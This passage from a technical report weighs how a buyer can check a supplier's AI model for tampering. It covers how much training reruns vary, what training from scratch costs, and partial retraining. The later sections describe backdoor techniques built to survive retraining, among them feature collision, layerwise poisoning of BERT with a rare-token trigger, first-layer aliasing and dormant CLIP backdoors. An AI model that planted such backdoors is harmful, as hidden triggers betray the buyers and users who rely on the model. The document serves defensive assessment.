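Three short runs started from the same initial weights and used the same code and type of GPU, but at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed after one step. The differences were a few millionths of the weights' overall size at that point and grew to about 2 per cent after 100 steps. By then, two runs on the same machine were almost as far apart as runs on different machines. The researchers suspect that the backward pass of attention caused the differences, but they did not isolate the cause.

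They trained two such reruns for the full 69,369 steps. At the end, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the released model's was 1.34 times the size of the weights. For two released models with different seeds, the figure was 1.42. Two unrelated lists of numbers of equal size are normally about $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ times that size apart, so by this measure the rerun had almost nothing in common with the original. Yet the two reruns predicted held-out text about as well as the released models.

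Runs that shared a seed had profiles that agreed barely more than those of runs with different seeds. After post-training, the average correlation among the released model and its two reruns was 0.844 (95 per cent interval 0.835 to 0.853). On the same data recipe, models with different seeds averaged 0.814, and copies of one run averaged 0.985. Sharing a seed closed only about 18 per cent of the gap between models with different seeds and copies of one run.

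Matching the hardware made no clear difference. The correlation between the two reruns, which were trained on the same type of GPU with the same software, was 0.851. The correlation between the first rerun and the released model was 0.839, a difference small enough to be chance. In two further runs, the team combined the initial weights of one released model with the data order of another. Models that shared only the initial weights, or only the data order, had correlations of 0.822, compared with 0.823 for models that shared neither.

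On harmless prompts, the reruns agreed slightly less than models with different seeds (0.819 versus 0.851). The small advantage of a shared seed therefore depends on the prompts.

### What a mismatch is worth as evidence

Chang and colleagues didn't study dishonest suppliers, so the consequences for a buyer are an inference. Evidence of tampering is only as strong as the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{observation}\mid\text{tampering})}{\Pr(\text{observation}\mid\text{honest training})}.$$

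With ordinary GPU software, a buyer's rerun will almost certainly produce different weights from the supplier's, even if the supplier is honest. A difference is therefore not evidence of tampering.

For the same reason, differences in behaviour are weak evidence. A prompt that got past one model at least nine times in ten did so on another run of the same recipe only 61 per cent of the time, and even for copies of one run the figure was 75 per cent. If the supplier's model complies with an odd request and the buyer's rerun refuses it, ordinary variation between runs is enough to explain the difference.

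Similar benchmark scores, in turn, are not evidence that the supplier did nothing wrong, since benchmarks are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

Setting a tolerance in advance doesn't solve the problem, as the team found in a trial run of a model with 150 million parameters. They had decided that the rerun's performance on each of eleven sets of held-out text should stay within 1 per cent of the released model's throughout training. The largest difference was 4.7 per cent. Under their rule they had to stop and investigate, so they trained a second run with the same settings for 7,500 steps. It differed from their first run by as much as the first run differed from Ai2's, and at some points by considerably more, so a buyer who applied the 1 per cent rule would have accused an honest supplier.

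A buyer could measure the normal variation by doing several reruns, but would need many. Suppose the buyer does ten and flags the supplier's model if it is the most extreme of the eleven on a chosen score. An honest supplier's model is just one more run, so it would be flagged by chance one time in eleven, or 9 per cent of the time. To reduce false alarms to 1 per cent, the buyer would need 99 reruns. Even then, the comparison would reveal only tampering that affects the chosen score.

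A buyer who uses the rerun instead of the supplier's model has to repeat the safety tests on it. Chang and colleagues tried 91 templates for disguising harmful requests. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on another run of the same recipe in only 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 67 per cent for copies of one run.

### Rerunning only the post-training

Reruns agree much more closely when they start from a trained model. Before the main experiment, Chang and colleagues tested their methods by repeating Ai2's post-training of OLMo 2 1B. They started from the weights named in Ai2's documentation, but the result was far from Ai2's released model. After the first round of fine-tuning, their weights were 4,955 units away from Ai2's. Changing the order of the examples moved the weights by only about 43 units.

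The cause was a wrong starting point. Ai2 had fine-tuned a different version of the base model, stored elsewhere in the same repository. When the researchers started from that version, their fine-tuned model was 15.6 units from Ai2's, and the two models' jailbreak profiles correlated at 0.997. They then repeated the next stage, preference training, starting from Ai2's fine-tuned model and using Ai2's seed. The resulting model was 1.72 units from Ai2's, about the same as the 1.67 units that separated two of their own identical runs.

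A rerun of the post-training can therefore catch a supplier who names the wrong base model or adds a substantial stage of undisclosed training. The two versions probably agree closely because post-training is short and changes the weights only slightly. A small malicious edit could still go undetected within the normal variation, and both versions would contain any backdoor in the base model. The test also did not include OLMo 2's reinforcement learning, where the models would train on their own diverging answers.

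When a supplier publishes no post-training data, a buyer may still be able to check which base model a chatbot came from. Chang and colleagues used one post-trained copy of each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference and matched the other copy to it by jailbreak profile. They identified the right run all 75 times, and 98 per cent of the time with just 50 random prompts. But the two copies' post-training differed only in the order of the examples, and different post-training could make the matching less accurate.

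### Closed models and deliberate sabotage

Open models let outsiders test whether a published recipe works. The DataDecide reruns reached the same quality as the originals, even though some settings had to come from old scripts. Small models can also help check claims about larger ones from the same recipe. In the Olmicro suite, a trend line through the four smaller models predicted the benchmark average of the largest to within 0.3 points. A buyer could train the smaller sizes and check whether the supplier's large model falls on the line, although a model with a hidden backdoor would still fall on it.

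Publishing the whole process also lets more people look for faults. Ai2 reports that independent researchers have used its releases to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge.

These results are much weaker evidence about closed models. The reruns used models with at most a billion parameters, and none included reinforcement learning. Leading suppliers train far larger models on undisclosed data, with long post-training, and their runs might vary more or less than DataDecide's. If a company trains deterministically, as DeepSeek does, repeating a run on the same machines might produce an identical model. A clean record for open models would not be reassuring about closed ones either, because a supplier who publishes everything runs a greater risk of being caught.

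The reruns also provide no direct evidence about sabotage, since the researchers did not plant any. They show how much honest runs can differ, but not whether a backdoored model would fall outside that range. Testing this would require training many models with the same recipe, some with a planted backdoor and some without, and checking whether an examiner who didn't know the trigger could tell the two groups apart.

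## Accounts of what training from scratch costs

A buyer who trains an independent replacement doesn't need to find out whether the supplier's model has a backdoor, but has to pay for the training and accept whatever abilities the budget allows. Published costs range from $73 to hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the models differ so much and partly because the accounts include different expenses.

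### From parameters to dollars

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token. The backward pass needs roughly twice as much arithmetic, which makes six operations per weight per token. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about

$$C = 6ND$$

operations. The true total is somewhat higher, because the rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention.

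Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the costs of AI:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{C}{\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per GPU-hour}$$

The peak speed is in operations per second, about 10¹⁵ for an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The most expensive combination of those assumptions gives a cost nearly five times that of the cheapest, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

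Training OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens required about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations by the six-operations rule. One H100 at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 2,700 hours to perform them. The actual run used 48 H100s for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $64,000 at $2 an hour. Most of the difference is due to Gensyn's exactly repeatable arithmetic, which limited utilisation to about 5 per cent.

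*OPEN-1B* records a speed for standard PyTorch that is 6.7 times that of the released run. At that speed, the same 48 GPUs would finish in 98 hours for about $9,400. A single machine with eight GPUs would avoid the slow network between machines and could finish in 16 days for about $6,200. All these dollar figures are calculated from reported times and speeds, not taken from invoices.

### What a few thousand dollars buys

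OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at the prices of the time. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported in January 2026 that he could train a model to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The $73 does not include the experiments that Karpathy and others ran to find the improvements. GPT-2 is also a very low standard. It wrote fluent paragraphs but could not reliably follow instructions, so few buyers would accept it in place of anything they use now.

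In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) trained models with two billion parameters from random weights on RTX 5090s, which are graphics cards for gaming computers. One version cost $4,370 and another $6,890. Both continue from the same first phase of 439 billion tokens. The cheaper version then trained on another 480 billion tokens, and the more expensive one trained on another 960 billion, bringing its total to 1.4 trillion.

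The team tested its models and others on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. The published scores average 55.5 for the cheaper version and 57.8 for the more expensive one. Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2024, averages 55.1. Its successors Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B average 60.7 and 65.3.

Luo and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores of models that they trained on different budgets:

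$$P=a+b\log_2(S-S_1)$$

*P* is the average score, *S* is the total cost, and *S*₁ is the $1,840 cost of the shared first phase. The constants *a* and *b* come from the fit. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the second-phase budget adds the same number of points, roughly 0.9 when calculated from the published figures.

The curve describes training on randomly shuffled data. The $6,890 version did better than the curve predicts for its price because the team put higher-quality text later in the run and averaged several late checkpoints. Reaching the same score with shuffled data would have cost about $16,550, more than twice as much. Matching Qwen3-1.7B through spending alone would take about eight more doublings of the budget, to well over $1 million. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the budgets the curve was meant for, but it suggests that a buyer who wants a better small model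 should look for better data and methods before renting more GPUs.

The team calculated these prices at $0.31 per GPU-hour, a rate it estimated by spreading the cost of its own machines and electricity over five years. RTX 5090s have no broad public rental market because NVIDIA's licence terms restrict their use in data centres. The team also modified NVIDIA's drivers to make the cards communicate faster, and it cannot publish all the changes. The calculated cost of the larger run on H100s is about $20,000, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and a price of $2 an hour.

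Even $2 an hour may be too low. Karpathy's $73 works out to $3 per H100-hour, and Luo and colleagues found H200s on a public rental site for $4 an hour in August 2026. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so paying that rate could roughly double the bills calculated at $2.

Price is also a poor guide to quality. The $6,890 version of Puro-2B scored 57.4 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question. OPEN-1B scored 25.9, about the score expected from guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Puro-2B scored 59.7 and OPEN-1B scored 1.5. The teams tested their models under different conditions, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Puro-2B trained on 3.5 times as many tokens, with far more mathematics and some examples of instructions.

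### What the price of a final run leaves out

The $6,890 covers GPU time for one successful pretraining run. Luo and colleagues state that it excludes data collection and preparation, small test runs, failed runs, post-training, evaluation, storage, networking and the researchers' work. The figure is useful to somebody who wants to repeat exactly that run, but it is not a budget for a whole project.

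Olmo 3 has the best cost records of any model in this range, because Ai2 published both its schedule and its GPU use. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training took nine. The project had exclusive use of 1,024 H100s, which cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

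This measure is broader than the usual one, which multiplies the GPU-hours of the successful runs by a market price. Ettinger and colleagues give DeepSeek V3's $5.576 million as an example of the usual measure, but their own figure also includes crashes, restarts and comparisons of settings. Problems like crashes and restarts can add about a quarter to the GPU-hours. At the reported full speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, the 5.5 trillion tokens of the main pretraining phase would take 780,000 GPU-hours, but the reported durations come to about 977,000.

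The $2.75 million does not cover Olmo 3.1 Think, whose extra 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs add about $226,000 at the same rate.

It also leaves out most of the work of developing the recipe. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the GPU-hours used to develop and train the Olmo 3 family, which has models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The final runs used 1.49 million GPU-hours. Experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings used another 6.85 million, or 82.2 per cent of the total. At $2 an hour, the final runs cost about $3 million and development about $13.7 million. The team also spent 4.9 million hours on a supercomputer's older AMD chips to generate synthetic training data. Morrison and colleagues count those hours separately because the chips are not comparable.

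Development took 68.5 per cent of the GPU time for pretraining, more than 91 per cent for every stage of post-training, and 97.5 per cent for mid-training, where the researchers tried many mixtures of data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the final post-training took 96,561 GPU-hours for the reasoning version and 7,128 for the version that answers directly. Generating long practice answers for reinforcement learning used most of the extra energy.

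Companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares were 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose spending became public when they listed on the stock exchange. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they come from financial records, while Morrison and colleagues measured GPU use directly. Because the two methods agree, they are good evidence that development usually costs several times as much as the final run.

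A buyer might not have to pay all of this. Denain and Wu argue that a company behind the leaders can skip many experiments because it already knows what works. A buyer who followed Olmo 3's published recipe exactly would pay close to the price of the final run. But a buyer who replaced Ai2's documents with their own vetted data would have to find a new mixture, the kind of work that took the largest share of experiments in the Olmo project.

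Followers also save money in ways that independent retraining rules out. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train on. A buyer who refuses to use any supplier's outputs cannot do this, so the budgets of companies like MiniMax may understate the cost of independent retraining.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. If the same proportion held for a project with Olmo 3's total GPU bill of about $16.7 million, salaries would raise the cost to between $24 million and $33 million. This is a very rough calculation, since a non-profit's ratio of staff to computing costs may be quite different.

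Hardware access is a separate obstacle, because a buyer who needs a thousand connected GPUs for two months may not find them at the hourly rate for a single GPU. Public funding is one answer to this problem. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded Ai2 $152 million, including $77 million from NVIDIA, to build open AI infrastructure for science. The new cluster came online in May 2026. The award is 55 times the $2.75 million cost of Olmo 3's final run, but only about nine times the GPU bill for the whole family. Other buyers can probably reduce their costs most by using a shared recipe whose development somebody else has funded.

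### The price of a leading model

AI companies rarely disclose what a particular model cost, so outsiders have to estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about $390 million. Using the low ends gives $130 million, and using the high ends gives $1.2 billion.

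More recent figures cover whole companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, Anthropic spends the equivalent of Ai2's $152 million award in about a day and a half. Much of this money pays for running models for customers, so the price of a training run can't be worked out from the total, but the total does show that the leading companies can afford runs far larger than almost any buyer could.

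The table compares final-run costs with the level of ability that each bought. Calculated figures use $2 per GPU-hour except for GPT-4.5.

| Model | Cost of the final run | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's small model | $73 | GPT-2, from 2019 |
| Puro-2B | $4,370 to $6,890 | A small open-weight model from 2024, before post-training |
| OPEN-1B | $64,000, or about $9,400 at ordinary speed (calculated) | No better than guessing on MMLU |
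| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion | About $510,000 (calculated) | Its base model falls between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in mathematics and coding |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion | About $3 million (calculated) | Close to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | $130 million to $1.2 billion (calculated) | A leading closed model in early 2025 |

The step from Puro-2B to Olmo 3.1 Think is the most important one for a buyer. Puro-2B, at a few thousand dollars, is a base model that continues text and gets about 40 per cent of school arithmetic problems wrong. For about $3 million, a buyer gets Olmo 3.1 Think, a finished assistant. It scored 78.1 per cent on the 2025 questions of AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, while Qwen 3 32B scored 70.9. It trailed Qwen by 57.5 to 67.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a smaller margin on coding.

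Qwen 3 32B was not a leading model even in 2025, and the leading companies have replaced their models several times since. A buyer who repeated Olmo 3's training at the end of 2026 would therefore get a capable assistant well over a year behind the best. Such an assistant may be good enough to summarise documents or answer routine questions, but for long programming projects or difficult research, the loss of ability could easily outweigh the added assurance.

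### Falling costs and a moving frontier

The argument for waiting is that training a model to any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Nobody has shown that the 2.5-fold annual fall in cost for GPT-2 applies to Olmo 3, but if it did, Olmo 3's $2.75 million run would cost about $28,000 in five years. Karpathy's GPT-2 comparison uses a tiny model and simple tests, and much of the saving came from an unusually thorough public effort to speed up that one task. Puro-2B is some evidence that costs are also falling for more useful models, though part of its saving comes from cheap gaming hardware and can't be repeated every year.

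Meanwhile, the leading companies keep spending more. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch data up to July 2026 and finds roughly tenfold growth since GPT-4 in 2023. That is closer to doubling each year, so growth may have slowed somewhat.

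As a rough calculation, suppose a leading run costs $390 million today and the price of matching it falls 2.5-fold a year. A buyer with a fixed budget of $3 million could then afford to match it in a little over five years. Next year's leading run will cost 2 to 2.4 times as much at these rates, so the price of matching it will take 0.8 to 1 year longer to fall to $3 million. Models that the leaders release one year apart therefore come within the buyer's budget about two years apart, which means the buyer's own models improve at roughly half the leaders' pace.

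The lag is much shorter for a buyer willing to download a model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. This makes independent retraining less attractive, because a buyer who retrains gives up a nearly current model for one that is years behind.

Both arguments are right, but for different buyers. Training from scratch is already affordable for an organisation that needs a modest assistant and can follow a published recipe, and it will probably become cheap. An organisation that needs to keep up with the best available models cannot rely on falling prices and has to use weights or outputs that somebody else produced. The cheaper treatments of a supplier's model are worth testing mainly for the benefit of this second kind of organisation.

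## Experiments on resetting and retraining the upper layers

A buyer who cannot afford to train a replacement can keep part of the supplier's model and retrain the rest on vetted data. In experiments, resetting and retraining weights removes many ordinary backdoors. But a supplier who expects partial retraining can plant the backdoor in the layers the buyer keeps.

### How partial retraining works

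The procedure has four steps, plus an optional fifth:

1. Choose a cut, the point that divides the network into lower and upper layers.
2. Keep the supplier's weights in the lower layers, which are nearest the input.
3. Reset the upper layers to random values.
4. Train the upper layers on vetted data. The lower layers stay frozen, meaning that training does not change them.
5. If the data and budget allow, unfreeze the lower layers and train the whole network further.

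Developers already do something similar, called transfer learning, to adapt a model to a new task. They replace the last layer, train it and perhaps a few of the layers below it, and leave the rest unchanged. Much of the evidence comes from transfer learning, so in many of these experiments only the last layer started from random values.

The main advantage is that the buyer needs much less data. In one of the experiments, a network trained on 2.6 million photographs of faces needed only about 6,000 more to recognise 65 new people. The saving in computation per example is smaller. Training takes roughly six operations per weight and token. Frozen lower layers still need the two used in the forward pass, so freezing half the weights reduces the average from six to four.

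The method is also plausible because lower layers tend to detect general features, such as edges or word forms, while upper layers turn those features into decisions. A backdoor looks like a bad decision, so one might expect to find it in the upper layers.

In most of these experiments, "vetted" means the researchers knew that no example in the retraining data contained the trigger, because they had planted the trigger themselves. This is an unusually strict standard, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't check the data for it so directly.

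### The feature-collision argument

The network can be written as

$$f(x)=h(g(x)),$$

where $g$ stands for the layers that the buyer keeps and $h$ for the layers that the buyer resets. The numbers that $g$ produces are the features of the input, and $h$ receives nothing else.

Let $x'$ be an input with the trigger, such as a stranger's photograph with a sticker on it. Let $x_t$ be an ordinary input from the class that the supplier wants the model to choose, such as a photograph of a company's director. If

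$$g(x')=g(x_t),$$

then

$$h(g(x'))=h(g(x_t))$$

for every possible $h$. The buyer's choice of random values, training data and training time makes no difference. Even correctly labelled examples of the trigger would not help, because $h$ receives the same numbers in both cases. Good retraining actually helps the attacker, since a model that recognises the director more reliably also accepts the sticker more reliably.

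In practice, the supplier can usually make the features only similar, not identical. Suppose they differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and $h$ never magnifies a difference by more than a factor of $K$. Each of the model's output scores then changes by at most $K\varepsilon$, so the answer stays the same if the winning score for $x_t$ leads by more than $2K\varepsilon$. But $K$ can be very large in an ordinary network, so only an experiment can show whether a near-collision survives retraining.

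The argument fails if the buyer also retrains $g$, because the two sets of features may then move apart. They may not, because training on clean data, which contain no triggered inputs, does not directly push them apart.

The backdoor also fails if it lies in the layers that the buyer resets. Suppose that $g$ only detects the sticker, and the supplier's original $h$ learned to respond to it. The reset erases that response, and nothing in the vetted data would teach it to the new $h$.

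### Backdoors in the layers that the buyer keeps

Yao, Li and colleagues set out an early version of this argument in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) and built backdoors based on it. In their main example, a supplier publishes a model that recognises celebrities, expecting a buyer to retrain it for a group that includes a target person. Before publishing the model, the supplier adjusts the lower layers so that any face with a small coloured square in the corner produces nearly the same features as the target's face. The supplier then puts back the original output layer. The published model has no output for the target, so a search through its outputs finds nothing suspicious. The buyer completes the backdoor by training the model to recognise the target.

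The team tested this on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. After the buyer's retraining, the attack succeeded on 96.6 per cent of triggered inputs for digits and on all of them for the other three tasks. The face recogniser with the backdoor was 91.8 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs, against 97.4 per cent for one that started from a clean model. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might have noticed that gap. In the other three tasks, the model with the backdoor was slightly more accurate than the clean one.

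The attack's success depended on which layers the buyer retrained. The supplier had matched the features at layer 14 of the 16-layer face model. The attack always worked when the buyer retrained only the layers above layer 14, but its success rate fell to zero when the buyer also fine-tuned any layer before layer 14. However, the model's accuracy also fell as the buyer retrained more layers on the same amount of data.

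A buyer doesn't know which layer the supplier used, but Yao and colleagues found it hard to plant the backdoor much lower. The lowest layers that worked well were layer 3 of 4 for digits, 6 of 8 for traffic signs, and 14 of 16 for faces and irises. Lower layers produce many more numbers, and the supplier's adjustments often failed to make all of them match. The team warned that an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed, so these results only weakly support choosing a low cut.

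*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor attack that reaches the lower layers of BERT, a language model that developers mostly use to classify text. Earlier attacks on BERT measured the training loss only at the last layer. This mainly changed the upper layers, the same layers that a buyer's fine-tuning changes most. Li and colleagues measured a loss at every layer, so the lower layers also learned to respond to the trigger, a rare token such as "cf".

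They then fine-tuned the whole model on clean film reviews. Afterwards, the trigger made the model misclassify 56.5 per cent of positive reviews as negative. The rates for two earlier attacks were 12 and 18 per cent, while a model without a backdoor misclassified 8.9 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 89.5 per cent, three percentage points below the clean model's.

These figures depend on how strongly the buyer fine-tunes. The learning rate in this test was at least twice what is normal for BERT. At the lowest rate the team tried, which is within the normal range, the earlier backdoors survived too. The new attack was also much weaker on long reviews, especially if the supplier had used data different from the buyer's. In that case it changed only 15 per cent of the answers, compared with 8.6 per cent for a clean model.

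The team also read an answer from each layer separately. After fine-tuning, the trigger still controlled the answers from the lower layers, and its effect faded only in the top few. This suggests that a buyer who reset those top layers would replace the part where fine-tuning had already weakened the backdoor. The team did not test a reset, so it is unclear whether new upper layers would respond to the trigger. They probably would if the lower layers give triggered text nearly the same features as negative reviews, which the supplier's training encourages.

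*Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor in the first layer of image models. In many of these models, the first layer samples the image at intervals instead of at every pixel. Coarse sampling can turn one pattern into another, an effect called aliasing. The attack alters the layer's weights so that a small number of pixels largely control its output. An attacker can then change those pixels in any image to make the layer's output resemble that of an image from another class. Because this happens before the second layer, there are almost no layers below the backdoor that a buyer could keep while retraining the rest.

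Altering the weights took 14 seconds on a small image classifier and required no retraining. After the team fine-tuned the whole network on clean images, the attack succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images was only 0.4 points lower than with a clean starting model. In the same test, the backdoor that Yao and colleagues had designed succeeded 24.3 per cent of the time, so fine-tuning every layer does not always reduce its success rate to zero. An older kind of backdoor, made just by poisoning the training data, succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time.

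The altered weights account for only part of the 98.9 per cent. Images made in the same way fooled an unaltered model 31.9 per cent of the time, though those images looked noticeably worse. The changes to the images are also more conspicuous than a small sticker because they spread visible noise across the image.

Training more layers did not weaken the attack in further tests on a Vision Transformer. The attack succeeded in 86 to 95 per cent of cases when the buyer trained only the last layer, and in 91 to 97 per cent when the buyer trained the whole network. Wei and colleagues suggest that the first layer receives small gradients, partly because the backdoor does little harm to performance on ordinary images. Such small gradients are a milder, practical version of the zero gradients in Goldwasser and colleagues' persistence proof.

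### Fine-tuning that activates a backdoor

A supplier can also use the buyer's fine-tuning as part of the attack. *Dormant Backdoor* (2026) demonstrates this with a backdoor in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The supplier simulates several steps of fine-tuning on its own images, measures how well the trigger works afterwards, and adjusts the original weights to make it work better. At the same time, the supplier trains the model to give nearly the same outputs as a clean model before the buyer fine-tunes it.

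The buyer in these experiments adapted CLIP to five image collections, using 16 images per class. The trigger worked less than 1 per cent of the time before this fine-tuning, and more than 99 per cent of the time on all five collections afterwards. Accuracy was close to a clean model's, with the largest loss just under two points. Seven existing defences failed to catch the backdoor.

The buyer in this study usually used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the originals frozen. When the buyer fine-tuned all the original weights instead, the trigger still worked 96.5 per cent of the time. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the optimizer also made little difference. Older backdoors mostly weakened under the same treatment, and one backdoor's success rate fell from 91.2 to 4.5 per cent on photographs of everyday objects.

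A buyer who tests a model before fine-tuning it therefore has to test it again afterwards, although the second test can also miss a hidden trigger. This result may not apply to partial retraining. The attack relies on the buyer's training starting from the supplier's weights, because the training steps it simulates need to resemble the real ones. Resetting layers would change the starting point and might keep the backdoor dormant, but the researchers did not test this.

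### Resets that remove ordinary backdoors

Resets have a better record against backdoors that the supplier did not design to survive retraining. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) reset about 20 per cent of the network's weights, chosen at random from every layer. The share rises from 1 per cent in the lowest layers to 27 per cent in the highest blocks. The buyer then trains the network to match the original's output probabilities on clean images, so the images don't need correct labels. This is a form of distillation in which the student starts with most of the supplier's weights.

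*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) describes a method that resets much less. It resets only suspicious units in the last layer, where each unit produces the score for one class. To find them, the researchers trained a copy of the model to do badly on clean images and recorded which units' weights changed most, because they expected units involved in a backdoor to change more than the others. They then returned to the original model, reset the suspicious units and fine-tuned the whole network, with a penalty that pushed the reset weights away from their old direction. In one example, they reset two of the ten units, or 1,026 numbers.

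The table gives averages over several kinds of backdoor. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Defence and task | Clean images used | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2,500, without labels | 97.2% → 3.7% | 92.7% → 91.6% |
| Pang and colleagues, traffic signs | 2,500, without labels | 97.5% → 0.5% | 97.9% → 97.1% |
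| Min and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 500, with labels | 98.2% → 1.2% | 90.1% → 90.7% |
| Min and colleagues, traffic signs | About 390, with labels | 94.9% → 2.5% | 91.9% → 97.1% |

The accuracy gains in the last two rows are somewhat misleading because one attack had badly damaged the models before the defence began. It left the traffic-sign model only 42.6 per cent accurate, and retraining repaired most of the damage. For the other attacks, the defence usually changed accuracy by only a few points in either direction.

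Plain fine-tuning did much worse. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on 2,500 labelled images without resetting anything, the attacks' average success rate was still 21.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 54.9 per cent on traffic signs. Most of the CIFAR-10 average came from one attack, which fine-tuning hardly affected. The reset and distillation together reduced that attack's success rate from 99.6 to 1.8 per cent.

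Neither study tested a backdoor designed to survive retraining, such as the ones in CLIP or in the first layer of an image classifier. The feature-collision argument suggests that such a backdoor could survive, particularly if only the last layer is reset. If triggered images have the same features as the target class, a new output unit that learns to recognise the target will also respond to the trigger. Removing the backdoor would then depend entirely on fine-tuning the lower layers to separate triggered images from the target class.

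### Resetting every layer but keeping the old features as a guide

If no layer of the supplier's model is safe to keep, a buyer can reset them all and use the old model only as a guide. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, trained a network from random weights to do two things at once: classify the buyer's images correctly and produce features similar to the old model's. In simplified form, the loss is

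$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{l}\big\|f_l(x,\theta)-f_l(x,\theta_0)\big\|^2.$$

Here $f_l$ gives the features at layer $l$, $\theta$ is the new weights, $\theta_0$ is the supplier's weights, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the new features should follow the old ones. The method also deliberately makes the match imprecise by dropping some features at random during training and averaging the weights from several late points in the run.

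In this study, the attacker used the public model to find small image changes that disrupt its features, then tried the same changed images on the buyer's adapted model. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model got wrong after the changes. Although the study did not involve planted backdoors, it is relevant because it measures how much of one model's weakness carries over to another that learned from it. The figures below are averages over five image collections, calculated from the published results for one network, ResNet-18.

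| Training method | Starting weights | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that also matches the old features | The supplier's | 74.3% | 83.0% |
| The same, after a full reset | Random | 31.8% | 81.7% |
| Renofeation, a full reset with imprecise matching | Random | 6.9% | 81.7% |
| Training without any help from the old model | Random | 5.5% | 67.9% |

Resetting the weights more than halved the attack's success rate and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the remaining weakness came through the features, since making the match less precise reduced the success rate to nearly that of a model trained without the supplier's help. But the old features also added almost 14 points of accuracy over training alone.

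A similar method might work against backdoors for the same reason as distillation. If none of the buyer's images contains the trigger, the new network has no backdoored response to copy. Chin and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that a buyer who copies the supplier's features too closely may copy unhelpful features along with the useful ones.

### Where to cut and how much clean data to use

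Starting the reset at a lower layer removes more of the supplier's work but makes the model harder to repair. Pang and colleagues compared three ways of resetting about a fifth of the weights in their CIFAR-10 models. All three resulted in low attack success, but not all resulted in low accuracy.

| Layers with the largest share of reset weights | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 3.7% | 91.6% |
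| Equal share in every layer | 3.9% | 91.4% |
| Lower | 2.1% | 86.3% |

For these ordinary backdoors, concentrating the reset in the lower layers instead of the upper ones removed slightly more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about five points. Resetting mainly the lower layers might still be necessary when the backdoor is located there.

Wei and colleagues tried to repair a model by resetting the first layer, where they had planted the backdoor. When they did this before fine-tuning, the model failed to learn because the upper layers received meaningless features. They then tried resetting the layer after fine-tuning, training it alone for 100 passes through the data and then the whole network for another 100. Accuracy on photographs of cats and dogs was still 7.1 points below that of a clean model for one network and 5.5 points below for another. They call this defence impractical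 but give no attack success rate for the repaired models, so the test shows how much accuracy is lost but not whether the reset removes the backdoor.

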